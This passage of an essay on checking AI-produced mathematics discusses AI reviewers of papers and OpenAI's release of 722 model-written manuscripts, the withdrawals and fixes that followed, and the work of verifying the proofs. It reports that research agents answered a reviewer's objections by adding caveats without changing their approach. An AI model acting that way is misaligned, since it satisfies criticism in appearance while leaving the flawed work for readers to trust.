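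More recent evidence favours critiques that a person can check. Epoch AI's review found real errors in an answer key that mathematicians had written and vetted. Astra identified the extra derivative in the Navier–Stokes code in under four minutes, although Bastounis and colleagues had told it which result worried them. The researchers then traced the difference through the code themselves.

A model's overall verdict is harder to assess. In the experiment with unpublished papers, the agents had access to a separate reviewer that saw only the finished PDF. Over fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed the worst faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected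 everything would have done just as well. Testing whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones would require some good papers too.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written largely by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count claims of a full solution for 63% of the 372 problems, or about 6% of all those given to the model. They also say that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. But four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal theorems matched the original problems.

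OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. A referee who read only one of those two might have approved it, because the mistake was in the paper it relied on. OpenAI says it found the problem in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a report that credits outside experts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs or correct claims or citations.

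The mathematicians quoted in the press were mostly giving first impressions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs without a Lean version would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. These opinions are useful for deciding what to read first, but they don't confirm any particular theorem.

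Poor writing makes a proof slower to confirm. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and it replied that this was "a serious hallucination." That verdict deserves no more trust than the proof until a specialist has checked the proof.

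Readers of the manuscripts are also only raters, because the model is not public and they can't ask it to justify a step or work out a consequence. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. Sutherland wants the company to also release the problems the model failed to solve. Those would help mathematicians judge how often the model gives a convincing wrong answer, though they would not show whether a given proof is right.

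For a result with a Lean proof, fairly little work remains. A specialist has to read the formal theorem and its definitions, compare them with the original problem, and search the literature for earlier solutions. For the other 58%, or about 216 results, someone has to read the whole argument. At a week each, that would take one specialist more than four years, and many of the results would take far longer than a week.

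OpenAI tried another approach for some of its next results, announced on 26 October. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain computing problems have no fast solution. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company published the model's output and asked outside experts, including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, to examine and explain it. Those scientists know the problem as well as anyone, but they are checking a claim that their own conjecture is false, so a second group with no stake in it should read the proof too. Another result concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that a committee of five physicists is keeping it private until they are convinced it is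 correct.
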